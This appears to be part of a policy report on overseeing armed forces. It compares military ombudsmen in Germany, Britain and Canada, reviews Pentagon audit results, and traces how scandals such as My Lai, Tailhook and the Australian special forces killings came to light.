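Between fiscal 2019 and 2023, audit-related counts turned up more than $16 billion of assets and stock that the department had not been tracking. Some of the items may have been useless, so this figure is not a measure of savings, but the department does not have to rebuy a part that its supply officers can find. Better stock records also helped the agency that supplies the military services fill about 59,000 overdue orders, worth $287 million. The army found extra zeros in its property data, an error that can distort how much money a base gets for repairs.

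The GAO estimates that the Pentagon avoided at least $5.5 billion of improper payments between 2020 and June 2023 by using its data platform more. That is roughly $1.6 billion a year, close to the audit's planned cost. But the department could have built the platform without an audit, so the savings are only partly due to the audits.

The audits have had less effect on the department's leaders. Rich Brady, who heads a professional society for military finance staff, said in Federal News Network's *New approach to the DoD's long-troubled audit effort takes new shape* (2026) that when a private company lacks a clean opinion, "somebody's getting fired". The law sets a deadline for the Pentagon but no automatic penalty for missing it. Common Dreams noted that the department announced its eighth failed audit two days after the Senate voted to authorise just over $900 billion in military spending.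 The president's latest request would raise the department's budget by 44 percent.

Legislators are understandably wary of cutting the budget after a failed audit because the cut could hurt soldiers who had nothing to do with the accounts. They could instead penalize senior officials, as they did when they withheld part of the Secretary's travel money. But penalizing a failed audit would also give officials a stronger motive to pass by counting everything once without fixing the broken controls. Congress would do better to penalize missed repairs, such as failing to retire an old system by the promised date.

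Another objection is that accounting rules made for companies suit armed forces poorly. Investors need to know what a company's assets are worth, but the Pentagon has no investors, and knowing what a destroyer cost in 1995 doesn't help an admiral decide where to send it. The Pentagon has asked for changes to several accounting standards, though DoW OIG attributes those requests to the limits of the department's computer systems.

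The objection is weaker than it sounds, because federal agencies follow standards written for government. It has some merit as an argument against spending years valuing old equipment, but almost none against checking that equipment exists and that the records show where it is, which commanders need to know as much as accountants do. Congress could ask auditors to publish the results of their physical counts separately from their findings on value, so that readers could see whether the army can find its trucks even if an invoice from the 1990s is missing.

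## Ombudsmen and parliamentary commissioners for the armed forces

Legislators can learn almost nothing from an army's accounts about whether sergeants bully recruits or barracks are fit to live in. Many democracies give such matters to an ombudsman. Sweden created the first ombudsman in 1809, after a long struggle between king and parliament, so that parliament could supervise how the king did his job. Norway set up an ombudsman's office only for soldiers in 1952, and West Germany followed in 1959.

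### Three designs

Ombudsmen differ most in whom they answer to. In Germany, parliament elects a commissioner who works for it. Britain has an independent office outside the military, but the Defence Secretary funds it and chooses its head. Canada's ombudsman works within the defence ministry and reports to the minister. The Dutch and Belgian inspectors general, who do a similar job, belong to the armed forces.

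| | Germany | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Soldiers, former soldiers, relatives and some others | Serving regulars and reservists, and certain relatives | Members of the forces and others in the defence community |
| Can it act without a complaint? | Yes | Yes, on welfare | Yes |
| Access to bases and files | Unannounced visits; officials can withhold state secrets | Unannounced visits at home, with notice abroad; the minister can refuse entry on security or safety grounds | Visits; officials can withhold secret or operational information |
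| Who can halt an inquiry? | Parliament's defence committee | Nobody directly, though ministers can exclude subjects with parliament's approval | The defence minister |
| Are its recommendations binding? | No | No | No |

Much of this comparison comes from Born, Wills and Buckland's *A Comparative Perspective of Ombudsman Institutions for the Armed Forces* (2011), a survey for DCAF, a Geneva centre that studies and advises on the governance of armed forces. They note that an inspector general who deploys with the troops can hear a complaint sooner and understand it better than an outsider. But he may find it harder to act independently, for the same reason that an American commander's inspector does.

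### Germany's commissioner

Article 45b of the German constitution makes the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces an auxiliary organ of the Bundestag, the national parliament, in overseeing the military. Any soldier can contact the commissioner without going through superiors, according to the Bundestag's *The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces*. The commissioner can also visit units unannounced, follow up press reports and examine serious incidents that units have to report. The Bundestag or its defence committee can order an inquiry. The commissioner reports publicly to parliament every year.

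According to the Bundeswehr's *Parliamentary Commissioner*, the Bundestag elects the commissioner for five years, and the commissioner is neither a member of the Bundestag nor a civil servant. This makes the office independent of the ministry, though not necessarily of the parties in power. The Bundestag elected Henning Otte in May 2025, after he had sat on its defence committee for 20 years. He belongs to the Christian Democrats, who were then leading the government. His predecessor, Eva Högl, also came from a governing party.

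The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces' *Annual Report 2025 (67th Report)* (2026) recorded 4,254 cases, 9 percent more than the year before and the most since 2016. Of these, 2,819 began with a petition from a soldier, a relative or a similar person, and 913 with a reported incident. The total comes to about 23 cases for every 1,000 soldiers. The rate has stayed above 20 since 2002, compared with between 10 and 17 for most of the Cold War. Soldiers may now have more to complain about or be more willing to complain.

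Staff counted 6,960 issues, and one case can involve up to three. About 42 percent concerned personnel matters such as postings, promotion and pay. Sexual offences accounted for 370 and violations of the democratic order, the category that covers political extremism, for 304. Only 127 concerned deployments abroad and the equipment used on them.

The office does not process anonymous petitions, of which it received 87 in 2025, but German law lets the commissioner withhold a petitioner's name from the ministry. This handles unsupported accusations better than Hegseth's promise to end anonymous complaints, because investigators can ask the soldier follow-up questions without revealing his identity to his commander.

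Otte's report covered much more than individual complaints. He found the military and its ministry top-heavy, the barracks dilapidated and disciplinary proceedings too slow. Parliament had exempted defence spending from Germany's borrowing limit, so he no longer accepted a lack of money as an excuse. He wrote that a return to conscription would be the logical next step if the new voluntary service failed to attract enough people. According to DW (2026), he also warned that about a fifth of recruits were dropping out.

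This makes it harder to distinguish an ombudsman from a lobbyist for the armed forces. A commissioner who wants a bigger, better-equipped army has good reason to expose bad housing, which drives soldiers away, but perhaps less reason to expose a scandal that would put off recruits. Otte's office did publish the extremism figures, and opposition legislators used them. The Left party noted, in a question that the government answered in June 2026, that incidents in the main extremism category had risen from 177 in 2023 to 275 in 2025 (Bundesregierung's *Rechtsextreme Vorfälle in der Bundeswehr 2025* (2026)).

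### From a smaller allowance to a corrected law

German soldiers on fixed-term contracts who leave after at least four years receive a transition allowance, generally 75 percent of their final salary, for one to five years. One former soldier complained to the commissioner that the authorities had cut his allowance when he took a job at a private company. If he had taken a job in the public service, he would have kept all of it.

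The cause was a drafting mistake in a law that took effect in January 2025. Legislators had meant to prevent all such cuts, but the text protected only some jobs. Once the defence ministry recognised the error, it ordered full payment to everyone affected, backdated to 1 January, and began to correct the law. The commissioner's account does not establish that this complaint alone alerted the ministry. Still, the case shows how complaints can reveal a flaw that nobody noticed when parliament passed the law, since the man affected noticed immediately that his payments had shrunk.

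Problems that require construction take far longer to fix. Soldiers in Rukla, Lithuania, had been asking for air conditioning in their quarters since 2021, and the armed forces finished installing it in 2025. A barracks in Berlin has needed a new mess hall since 2008. A temporary one opened in September 2025, after a year's work, and the permanent one is due by 2030. The commissioner can embarrass the ministry over such delays, but many projects depend on building authorities run by Germany's states, which have their own priorities.

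It is hard to tell how much the reports matter on the largest problems. In March 2025, as the parties were debating whether to borrow more for defence, Högl warned that the armed forces were ageing and shrinking, according to Reuters' *Report says German military is ageing and shrinking as parties seek funding* (2025). Parliament soon agreed to the borrowing. The report gave supporters fresh evidence, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine was surely a much stronger reason to borrow.

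### Britain's path to a commissioner

Britain's first office of this kind, the Service Complaints Commissioner, followed an inquiry into the deaths of young recruits at an army base. From 2008 the commissioner could pass a complaint to the chain of command, monitor how officers handled it and report to ministers and parliament on whether the system was fair. She could not investigate or decide complaints herself, so recruits who distrusted their officers still had to rely on officers to resolve their complaints.

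In 2016 a Service Complaints Ombudsman took over, with the power to investigate. The ombudsman could review an officer's refusal to accept a complaint, look into delays, and examine how the services had handled a case and whether the complaint was justified. But she could act only after someone made a formal complaint. If hundreds of families lived in damp houses and none of them made one, she could not open an inquiry into housing. The Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces Commissioner Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) acknowledged this gap and named the German commissioner as the inspiration for filling it.

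The Armed Forces Commissioner Act 2025 abolished the ombudsman and gave her functions to a new commissioner with wider powers. Under the act's section on *General service welfare*, the commissioner may investigate any matter that arises from military service and may materially affect the welfare of service members or their families. She may enter military premises, copy documents and require people there to explain them. She may visit British bases without notice if giving notice would defeat the purpose of the visit. She may not enter service housing unless the people living there invite her in.

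The Defence Secretary can block a visit on grounds of national security or anyone's safety. An American Secretary who stops an inspector general's inquiry must explain why to Congress, but the British section imposes no such duty. The Defence Secretary also receives the commissioner's welfare reports first, has 30 sitting days to lay them before Parliament, and can remove material on the same two grounds. He must consider her recommendations but does not have to accept them.

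Mariette Hughes, the last ombudsman, supported the change. She told legislators that the best feature of the German system was the commissioner's voice in parliament, where Högl had a permanent seat and attended the sessions (Hansard's *Armed Forces Commissioner Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2024)). The British commissioner has no such seat. Hughes also noted that the British office, unlike the German one, would oversee the services' own complaints system (Hansard).

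Lincoln Jopp, a Conservative member of the House of Commons Defence Committee, objected that the new office would undermine the chain of command, which he thought should do better itself. His objection is weaker because the commissioner cannot give orders, though she can tell senior officers what their subordinates have left out. At the committee's *Pre-appointment hearing for the Armed Forces Commissioner* (2026), the new commissioner said that information travelling up the ranks sometimes has "some of the corners knocked off it".

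### How the Defence Secretary filled the post

In June 2025 the UK government promised a full, regulated public appointment process for the new post of Armed Forces Commissioner (UK Parliament, *Armed Forces Commissioner Recruitment*, 2025). That process failed to produce an appointment. The Defence Secretary then appointed a commissioner directly for one year, without competition, according to BAFF's *Defence Committee endorses interim appointment of Polly Miller-Perkins as Armed Forces Commissioner* (2026).

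Polly Miller-Perkins, a retired air commodore, told the defence committee that a former colleague had contacted her about three weeks earlier to ask why she had not applied. The Defence Secretary, John Healey, interviewed her online with at least one of his political advisers in the room. The committee endorsed her, and she took office on 30 March 2026. In April the government said it would open a competition for the permanent post later in the year (Sandher-Jones (2026), in *Armed Forces Commissioner*).

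Miller-Perkins knows the complaints system unusually well, having made a complaint, faced one and judged others. She also promised to resign her reserve commission. But she told the committee she might apply for the permanent post, and the minister whose department she investigates would choose who gets it. Her first year is when she most needs to show soldiers that she will criticise him, and although she may well do so, they have only her word for it.

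Parliament could have avoided the problem by adopting a proposal from Lord Beamish, a Labour peer, to require both chambers to approve the Defence Secretary's candidate (Hansard's *Armed Forces Commissioner Bill Debate*, 2025). Instead, the committee can question a candidate and publish its opinion, but it has no veto. Australia, by contrast, handled a similar vacancy by opening its new Defence and Veterans' Service Commission in September 2025 under an acting head, Penny McKay, who then won a five-year term after open recruitment (DVSC's *Inaugural Commissioner Appointed*).

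### Canada's ombudsman and the minister

Canada created its ombudsman in 1998, after soldiers on a peacekeeping mission in Somalia committed abuses, including the killing of a Somali teenager. The office is outside the chain of command and can open its own investigations and mediate disputes. But it answers to the defence minister, who can suspend or end an inquiry.

No minister had used that power when Born and colleagues collected their data in 2009. This is limited reassurance, since an ombudsman who expects a minister to stop an inquiry may not start it. Officials had refused to give the office information, which had happened only in Canada and Germany among the 15 institutions surveyed. The German case shows that officials may withhold information even from an office of parliament.

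Born and colleagues found that only the military ombudsmen of Germany and Austria could take complaints from the general public. Canada's ombudsman could not, so the family of the boy whose death helped lead to the office's creation could not have complained to it.

### What the DCAF surveys found

All of the 15 institutions except those in Belgium, Ireland and Britain could start investigations on their own initiative, and Britain has since changed its law. In those three countries and the Netherlands, the defence ministry funded the office and the defence minister could dismiss its head. The British commissioner at the time said this funding had never threatened her independence, but the Irish ombudsman thought it undesirable because cuts to the ministry's budget could directly affect the office's work.

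None of the institutions could enforce its recommendations on its own authority, although those in Austria, Romania and Slovenia could sometimes go to court. The others relied on persuasion, appeals to a minister or parliament, and publicity. Austria also requires its defence ministry to answer the complaints commission's annual report in writing to parliament, as it did in *Stellungnahme zum Jahresbericht 2025 der Parlamentarischen Bundesheerkommission für Beschwerdewesen* (Bundesministerium für Landesverteidigung, 2026). Having to reply in public prevents the ministry from simply ignoring a recommendation, though it can still reject one.

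The institutions estimated how many of their recommendations the authorities carried out. Sweden, Finland, Norway and three others reported nearly 100 percent, Canada 71 percent, Germany and the Netherlands 70 percent, and Poland 60 percent. Canada's ombudsman, whom a minister can overrule, thus reported about the same rate as Germany's commissioner, whom parliament elects. This does not show that independence matters little, because the offices judged their own success and a high rate may reflect undemanding requests, as it may for India's defence committee. The survey also did not measure the inquiries that a dependent office never opened.

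Most institutions named a shortage of money and staff as their biggest problem. DCAF's *Ombuds Institutions for the Armed Forces* (2017), a set of seven case studies, gives an extreme example from Bosnia and Herzegovina, where DCAF itself was paying one of the military commissioner's employees. In Kyrgyzstan, the ombudsman had strong legal powers but gave the armed forces low priority, so soldiers had to rely on the military's internal channels. Because DCAF promotes these offices, its criticisms of them are more persuasive than its praise.

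### What ombudsmen catch and what they miss

Ombudsmen are most useful where the person harmed knows about the harm, has the right to complain and wants something that the ministry can provide. Complaints about pay, housing, bullying and promotion meet these conditions. An office that hears from thousands of soldiers a year can also spot low morale that commanders play down.

A complaints system works less well for sexual misconduct, because many victims never report it. Högl pressed for research into these unreported cases, and the German defence ministry has commissioned a study of their causes, extent and effects (Königseder, in *Wehrbeauftragter Otte*). The ministry gave the work to the armed forces' own research centre, so soldiers will need convincing that their answers are confidential.

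Ombudsmen have a much more limited record on military operations. The number of German issues about deployments in 2025 was low, at 127, partly because fewer than 1,000 soldiers were serving on missions mandated by the Bundestag at the end of the year. In the 2009 survey, when Germany had thousands of troops in Afghanistan, about 30 percent of complaints came from deployments abroad, though such complaints are often about boots or leave. Only eight of the 15 institutions said they monitored whether the armed forces obeyed human rights law and the laws of war, and only two of those eight dealt exclusively with the military.

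By design, British law keeps the commissioner away from the most serious cases. She cannot investigate a matter that is or was the subject of a criminal investigation, a military inquiry or a public inquiry. Her office also does not interfere in operations, according to its presentation to a 2026 conference (Armed Forces Commissioner (2026)). The rule on crimes is sensible because a second set of interviews could ruin a prosecution. But it also makes her unlikely to expose a general's crime or to find out why the police failed to expose it.

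If the soldier who refused to back the false report about the farmer's shooting were British, he could ask the commissioner to look into how his squad was treating him. She could investigate that as a welfare matter and pass what she learned about the shooting to the police. The farmer's brother could not ask her to investigate. Germany's office is open to more people, but only about 21 of the 2,819 petitions it received in 2025 came from people other than current or former soldiers and their families.

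## How major military scandals came to light

On 16 March 1968 American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. By noon the next day, five officers had heard some version of a pilot's complaint about the killings, but the public did not learn of them for 20 months. Inquiries into My Lai and later scandals show who knew, whom they told and where the information stopped.

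### My Lai

An American infantry company entered the hamlet of My Lai, met no resistance, and shot the inhabitants, almost all of them women, children and old men. Using only American testimony, the army later counted at least 175 to 200 dead, and its criminal investigators thought the toll across the wider village might exceed 400.

Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed several times to try to stop the killing, then reported it to his company commander, Major Frederic Watke, shortly before noon. Other airmen confirmed his account, and some put the number of dead above 100. Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report*, which reproduces the main findings of a later army inquiry, describes how the complaint lost force as officers passed it up the chain of command. Watke took it to the lieutenant colonel in charge of the operation, who later said he could find nothing to support it. Watke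 believed he was lying, but waited until ten that night to tell his own superior. The two told a general the next morning, without writing anything down or flying over the hamlet to check.

Officers on the ground reported much smaller numbers of civilian dead, first six to eight, then 12 to 14, then 20. Colonel Oran Henderson, the brigade commander, ordered troops back to My Lai to count the bodies. Major General Samuel Koster, who commanded the division, heard the order over the radio and cancelled it.

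Koster then told Henderson to investigate his own brigade. Henderson interviewed Thompson, questioned the company's captain, and asked 30 to 40 soldiers as a group whether they had seen any atrocities. In April a Vietnamese district chief wrote that American troops had killed more than 400 people in one hamlet and 90 in another. In response, Koster asked Henderson to put his findings in writing. Henderson's two-page report left out Thompson, attributed 20 deaths to artillery and crossfire, and dismissed the rest as enemy propaganda.

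Ron Ridenhour, a soldier from outside the company, pieced the story together from the accounts of men who had been there. On 29 March 1969, by then a civilian, he described it in a letter to the president, 23 members of Congress and several senior officials, so no single office could suppress it. The army's chief of staff passed the letter to the inspector general, whose investigator later described the work in American Heritage (1990). The investigator could order soldiers to testify but not civilians, so he travelled from motel to motel with a court reporter, wearing his combat decorations to gain the trust of former infantrymen.

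The investigator's most important witness was Paul Meadlo, who had lost a foot to a mine the day after the massacre and had left before the company could settle on a common version of events. On 16 July Meadlo confessed that he had shot villagers on the orders of Lieutenant William Calley. In 11 weeks, the investigator had established facts that the division had failed to uncover in a year.

The army charged Calley in early September, and *The New York Times* ran a short item that almost nobody followed up. On 22 October a columnist gave the freelance reporter Seymour Hersh a tip. Hersh found Calley's lawyer, then Calley himself, and published his first story three weeks later. A Cleveland newspaper soon printed pictures that an army photographer had taken at My Lai and kept from the authorities. On 26 November, 13 days after Hersh's story, the army ordered Lieutenant General William Peers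 to find out why its first investigations had failed.

The army had therefore identified the main suspect before the press did, but it set up the inquiry into the cover-up only after the public knew about the massacre. Peers also had much better evidence than a reporter could collect. His staff took testimony from more than 350 witnesses, according to the Department of the Army. Hersh (1969) wrote in *I sent them a good boy and they made him a murderer* that the helicopter pilot, Thompson, had died the day after the massacre, but Thompson was alive and had testified to the army that June.

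The army charged 25 men and convicted only Calley, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *William Calley Jr. and the My Lai Massacre*. He received a life sentence but served less than four years, mostly under house arrest. A court-martial acquitted Henderson. Koster lost a star and a medal, although his fellow officers argued that he had only followed an old army practice of protecting his men, according to TIME's *A Star Is Lost*.

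### Tailhook

In September 1991 thousands of naval aviators gathered in Las Vegas for the annual convention of the Tailhook Association, a private club. On the last night, men lining a hotel corridor assaulted women who walked through it. One was Lieutenant Paula Coughlin, a helicopter pilot and an admiral's aide. She telephoned the admiral the next morning to complain, but he, a former president of the association, did little. After some weeks she wrote to a more senior admiral, and the Naval Investigative Service opened a criminal investigation on 11 October.

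Senior US Navy officers had known about the Tailhook convention's excesses since at least 1985, when a vice admiral passed on a description of it as "a rambunctious drunken melee". The navy kept flying people there, including about 1,600 in 1991.

Navy investigators interviewed some 2,100 witnesses, but by April 1992 they had identified only 26 victims and three suspects. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Tailhook 91* (1992) attributes the poor results to the inquiry's narrow scope. Investigators questioned junior officers almost exclusively, and only about the assaults. When witnesses volunteered information about other offences, the investigators' managers did not widen the inquiry. The Navy also made no systematic attempt to learn whether any admiral had been near the corridor where the assaults took place.

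The navy's inspector general ran a parallel inquiry with six people who also had other duties. He interviewed very few of the senior officers who had attended, because he thought that holding individuals responsible would look like a "witch hunt". His team and the investigative service barely cooperated, partly because he had recently criticised the service in an inspection.

Civilian leadership also failed. The Under Secretary of the Navy, who was supposed to supervise both inquiries, said he had thought his role was only to gather information. Barbara Pope, an assistant secretary, warned at weekly meetings for months that the investigators were ignoring senior officers. The head of the investigative service told her that many female navy pilots were topless dancers or prostitutes. Pope raised her concerns about him with the navy's top lawyer but did not report the remark to the Under Secretary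 or the Secretary.

Newspapers had covered the convention since the autumn, and the thin results of the navy's investigation drew more criticism. It also emerged that the investigative service's report had left out an interview about Navy Secretary Lawrence Garrett's presence in one of the party suites. On 18 June 1992 Garrett asked the Pentagon's inspector general to take over. Coughlin told her story publicly that month, and Garrett resigned.

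The new team had more than 40 investigators, who interviewed people at air stations across the United States and on four aircraft carriers. They collected more than 800 photographs, issued 19 subpoenas and gave 34 lie-detector tests. In its second report, the Department of Defense Inspector General found that men at the convention had assaulted 83 women and seven men. The Inspector General also implicated 117 officers in misconduct or failures of leadership and found that 51 people had made false statements to investigators.

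The second inquiry interviewed 2,911 people, only about 40 percent more than the navy's criminal investigators had, but found more than three times as many victims. Publicity may have encouraged some of them to talk, but the inspector general's team also asked about more kinds of misconduct, questioned people of every rank, and did not have to protect the navy's leaders. It started ten months after the convention, when memories had faded and officers had had time to agree on what to say, and no court-martial convicted anyone.

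### Australia's special forces

Australian special forces fought in Afghanistan for more than a decade, and rumours that some had murdered prisoners circulated among them for years. Around the end of 2015 their commander, Major General Jeff Sengelman, became concerned about what he was hearing. He had asked a sociologist, Samantha Crompvoets, to study the culture of his command. Insiders told her about unlawful killings, though they said they had not seen any themselves. They may have found her easier to talk to because she had no power to charge anybody.

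Sengelman took her findings to the head of the army, Angus Campbell, who in March 2016 asked the military's inspector general to investigate. The inspector general holds a statutory office outside the chain of command and can compel anyone to testify. He assigned the investigation to Paul Brereton, a state supreme court judge who was also a reserve general.

The Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force's *Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (2020) describes how Brereton's team had no list of crimes to investigate and first had to find out what the rumours were. The team interviewed former commanders and a sample of soldiers of all ranks, but nearly all of them denied knowing anything. It got better leads from confidential informants, a United Nations list of civilian casualties and newspaper advertisements, including some in Dari for Afghans living in Australia. The team then traced each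 rumour to a place and date, and searched the special forces' archive for the reports and photographs of that mission.

Brereton said the inquiry took four years mainly because members of a closed community needed time before they would speak honestly. To encourage them to talk, Campbell had suggested that investigators might delay sending evidence to the police. This made it easier to learn the truth but harder to punish anyone, because witnesses who were compelled to talk may refuse to repeat their accounts to prosecutors.

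After interviewing 423 witnesses, Brereton found credible information that 25 current or former members of the forces had taken part in the unlawful killing of 39 people or the cruel treatment of two others. None of the killings happened in the heat of battle, and most of the victims were prisoners. Some patrol commanders, who were corporals or sergeants, had ordered new soldiers to shoot a captive as their first kill. Soldiers carried spare weapons and radios to place beside the bodies in photographs, so that the dead would look like fighters.

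Routine reporting missed the killings in Afghanistan partly because superiors received a tidy account of each mission, with photographs to support it. But Brereton found that the military had ignored Afghans who complained, and that soldiers had no safe way to report their comrades, according to BTPM (2020). A later inquiry, summarised in the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force's *IGADF Afghanistan Inquiry*, did not find that commanders had known of war crimes or reasonably suspected them. According to The Strategist, an Australian defence journal, concealment by small patrols is not enough to explain so many years of ignorance.

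Reporters told the public about suspected unlawful killings before the Brereton inquiry finished. In 2017 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation published stories based on secret files leaked by David McBride, an army lawyer. McBride had leaked them because he thought the military was investigating its soldiers too zealously, but the reporters saw evidence of unlawful killings in them. Police charged the first soldier with murder in 2023, and a court sent McBride to prison in 2024.

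### Six more cases

A fellow soldier gave Joseph Darby, a military policeman at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, a disc of photographs that showed guards abusing naked prisoners. In January 2004 Darby passed them to army criminal investigators, who acted quickly. By March, Major General Antonio Taguba had documented the abuse and the army had begun to charge soldiers. Red Cross delegates had complained about conditions at the prison the previous autumn, with much less effect. CBS broadcast the photographs in April, and further inquiries then examined how decisions higher up had contributed.

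At Walter Reed, the army's main hospital in Washington, the wards were good, but some wounded outpatients lived in a mouldy building and waited months for paperwork. Patients and relatives had complained for years, a congressman had raised cases with the hospital's commander, and the online magazine *Salon* had reported on poor care in 2005. Little changed until *The Washington Post* described the building in February 2007. Within two weeks, the hospital's commander and the Secretary of the Army had lost their jobs.

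Leonard Francis, a contractor known as "Fat Leonard", supplied American warships in Asian ports. He bribed navy officers with cash, hotel stays and prostitutes, and overcharged the navy by at least $35 million. Navy staff had questioned his bills for years. The Naval Criminal Investigative Service opened and closed more than two dozen inquiries from 2006 on, but Francis had bribed one of its agents to send him the files. Other agents eventually planted a false report that they had dropped the case, and arrested him when he came to San Diego in 2013.

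During the war in Afghanistan, British officers held written evidence of possible murders by their special forces. A former chief of staff of the special forces told a public inquiry that he believed his superiors had kept the allegations from the military police for fear of disrupting operations and harming morale (BBC, *SAS troops accused of war crimes not referred to police*). The military police began to investigate in 2014 and closed the case five years later without charging anyone. A retired chief constable found that they had led the investigation poorly and given it too few resources (Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan, *Independent Report finds serious failings in Royal Military Police investigation*). The government announced the public inquiry in December 2022, after lawsuits by Afghan families and a BBC investigation. Afghanistan Analysts Network (2025) notes that if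 the inquiry's judge recommends new criminal investigations, the same military police force would lead them.

*Maclean's* magazine described widespread sexual assault in the Canadian military in 1998 and again in 2014. After the second article, a retired Supreme Court judge, Marie Deschamps, found a sexualised culture in which many victims were afraid to report. In 2018 the military ombudsman, Gary Walbourne, tried to show the defence minister evidence of misconduct by General Jonathan Vance, the country's highest-ranking officer. The minister refused to look at it because, he said, politicians should stay out of investigations. He referred the matter to officials, but Walbourne would not give them details without the complainant's consent. The allegations stayed private until Global News reported them in 2021.

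Everyone who watched the live video of the American attack on a boat on 2 September 2025 could see that two men had survived the first strike. Admiral Frank Bradley ordered the second strike, which killed them, according to Michigan Public's *Senate passes $901 billion defense bill*. *The Intercept*, an investigative news site, reported within about a week that the military had killed survivors, but most politicians took little notice until late November, when *The Washington Post* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said to "kill everybody". The White House denied this, according to Garcia's *Republicans join Democrats to make military pay hikes contingent*. Congress then began pressing for the unedited video.

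| Case | Who raised it, and with whom | What official bodies did | Time until press or court exposure | What made it public | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Lai | Pilot, to his commander; later an ex-soldier, to Congress and the army | Brigade investigated itself; army inspector general found the truth | 20 months | Hersh's stories and an army photographer's pictures | One conviction; two generals censured |
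| Tailhook | Victim, to her admiral | Narrow navy inquiry, then a wide one by the Pentagon's inspector general | Under 2 months | Newspapers, then the victim herself | Navy Secretary resigned; no court-martial convictions |
| Abu Ghraib | Military policeman, to army investigators | Prompt criminal inquiry and Taguba's report | About 6 months | CBS and *The New Yorker* | 11 soldiers convicted; one general demoted |
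| Walter Reed | Patients and families, to the hospital and Congress | Little before the exposé; several reviews afterwards | At least 2 years | *The Washington Post* | Army Secretary and senior medical officers lost their posts |
| "Fat Leonard" | Navy staff, to superiors and investigators | Many closed inquiries, then a sting | About 7 years from the first inquiries | Arrests and court papers | Francis sentenced to 15 years; many officers pleaded guilty, but some convictions later collapsed |
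| Australia | Insiders, to a sociologist | Four-year inquiry by the military's inspector general | 4 to 8 years | Leaked files, then Brereton's report | Some commanders lost medals; murder charge in 2023 |
| Britain | Officers, to special forces headquarters | Weak police inquiry, then a public inquiry | About 6 years | Press reports and lawsuits | No convictions from the military police investigation |
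| Canada | Victims, to superiors; later the ombudsman, to the minister | External reviews in 2015 and 2022 | Decades | *Maclean's*, then Global News | Vance pleaded guilty to obstructing justice |
| Boat strike | Unnamed sources, to reporters | Committees questioned the admiral and saw video | About a week; 12 weeks until wide attention | *The Intercept*, then *The Washington Post* | None announced |

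### Who raised the alarm and who found the scale

In at least eight of the nine cases, somebody inside the armed forces or under their care complained to an official before the story broke. The complaint often reached someone with a reason to play it down, such as the commander of the troops involved, a former president of the association, or headquarters staff worried about morale. Ridenhour and Darby had more success because they went around the people responsible.

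None of the nine cases began with an audit or a scheduled inspection. The Crompvoets study comes closest, since Sengelman commissioned it to examine a whole command. Crompvoets's interviews suggest that a general inquiry into how a unit works can draw out complaints that soldiers won't take to a hotline.

Reporters gave the public its first full account in every case except the navy bribery scandal, but some official investigations had already begun. Army investigators were working on My Lai and Abu Ghraib when the stories appeared, and Brereton had been investigating for more than a year before the Australian leak. Publicity about My Lai and Abu Ghraib added pressure to investigate the more senior officers who had hidden a crime or created the conditions for it.

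Official investigators were better at finding out how much had happened, if they did not work for the people under suspicion. They could read secret files and question hundreds of witnesses. The British military police also had legal powers, but they learned of the special forces' concerns years late and then investigated poorly.

Even the best inquiries led to few convictions. An honest first investigation would probably have helped in both the Tailhook and My Lai cases, because by the time a better one began, witnesses had dispersed and many had stopped cooperating. The "Fat Leonard" case produced more guilty pleas, probably because bribery leaves hotel bills, emails and bank records that prosecutors can use without relying on one officer to accuse another.

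### Why famous cases are a biased sample

Problems that inspectors catch early rarely become scandals. Suppose an army has 100 serious problems in a year. Routine inspections find 60, and commanders fix them before the press takes an interest. Insiders expose ten others, which become scandals, and 30 stay hidden. Somebody who studied only the scandals would conclude that only insiders find problems, although inspections found six times as many.

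Omitting the 30 hidden problems biases the evidence in the other direction. In every known scandal an alarm eventually worked, so a list of scandals excludes cases where a witness never spoke up or a commander buried the complaint. Alarms may fail far more often than these nine cases suggest.

How well known a scandal becomes also depends on things that have little to do with the harm done. The photographs from Abu Ghraib shocked people who might have ignored a written report, and a sex scandal involving admirals will get more attention than a scandal about spare parts. The drafting error that cut German soldiers' transition allowances affected people across the forces, but the ministry corrected it and few outsiders heard of it.

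The nine cases therefore can't show what share of misconduct each kind of overseer catches. They are much better evidence of how investigations fail, because the later inquiries had the earlier investigators' files. Henderson's group interview and the navy's failure to question admirals were bad practice, however common they may be.

### What fraud investigators report

Fraud examiners have a larger sample of cases, which were not selected for being famous. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about cases they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their employers in 143 countries and territories. According to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026), tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, and a typical fraud had lasted 12 months before it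 was detected.

The share of frauds exposed by tips was also 43 percent in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024*, more than three times the 14 percent found by internal audit, the next most common route. Reviews by managers found 13 percent and external audit about 3 percent. The rest came to light in other ways, such as document checks, automated monitoring and accident.

These figures support the view that people who see wrongdoing are the best single source of information about it. But more than half of the frauds came to light without a tip, which would not be clear from the scandals alone. Internal auditors and managers together found more than a quarter. External audits found few, which is unsurprising because a well-disguised fraud can leave the accounts accurate.

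The survey also has a selection problem, because it includes only frauds that somebody detected and a member of the association investigated. Tips are probably rarer in armed forces than in companies, partly because a soldier who reports a colleague may have to go on patrol with him the next day.

Outsiders played a larger part in the fraud cases than in most of the military ones. In the 2026 survey, employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and vendors 11 percent, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. A company has commercial reasons to listen when a customer complains about a bill. The Vietnamese district chief and the Afghan families were also outsiders, but the officers who received their complaints found it easier to believe their own soldiers.

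## Building civilian oversight after military rule

Investigators of the American and Australian scandals could turn to existing courts, legislatures and civilian ministers. A country leaving military rule has to build these institutions while officers of the old regime still command the troops.

### The usual order of reform

Narcís Serra, a former mayor of Barcelona, was Spain's defence minister from 1982 to 1991 and later advised governments in Latin America and eastern Europe. In *Controlling the Armed Forces in Democratic Transitions* (Serra, 2002), he divides reform into two stages. In the first, the armed forces stop intervening in politics. In the second, civilians take charge of defence policy and of the forces themselves. The steps usually come in roughly this order:

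| Step | What the armed forces lose | Who has most reason to resist |
|---|---|---|
| Remove officers from politics | Cabinet posts, seats in parliament, control of police and intelligence | Senior generals |
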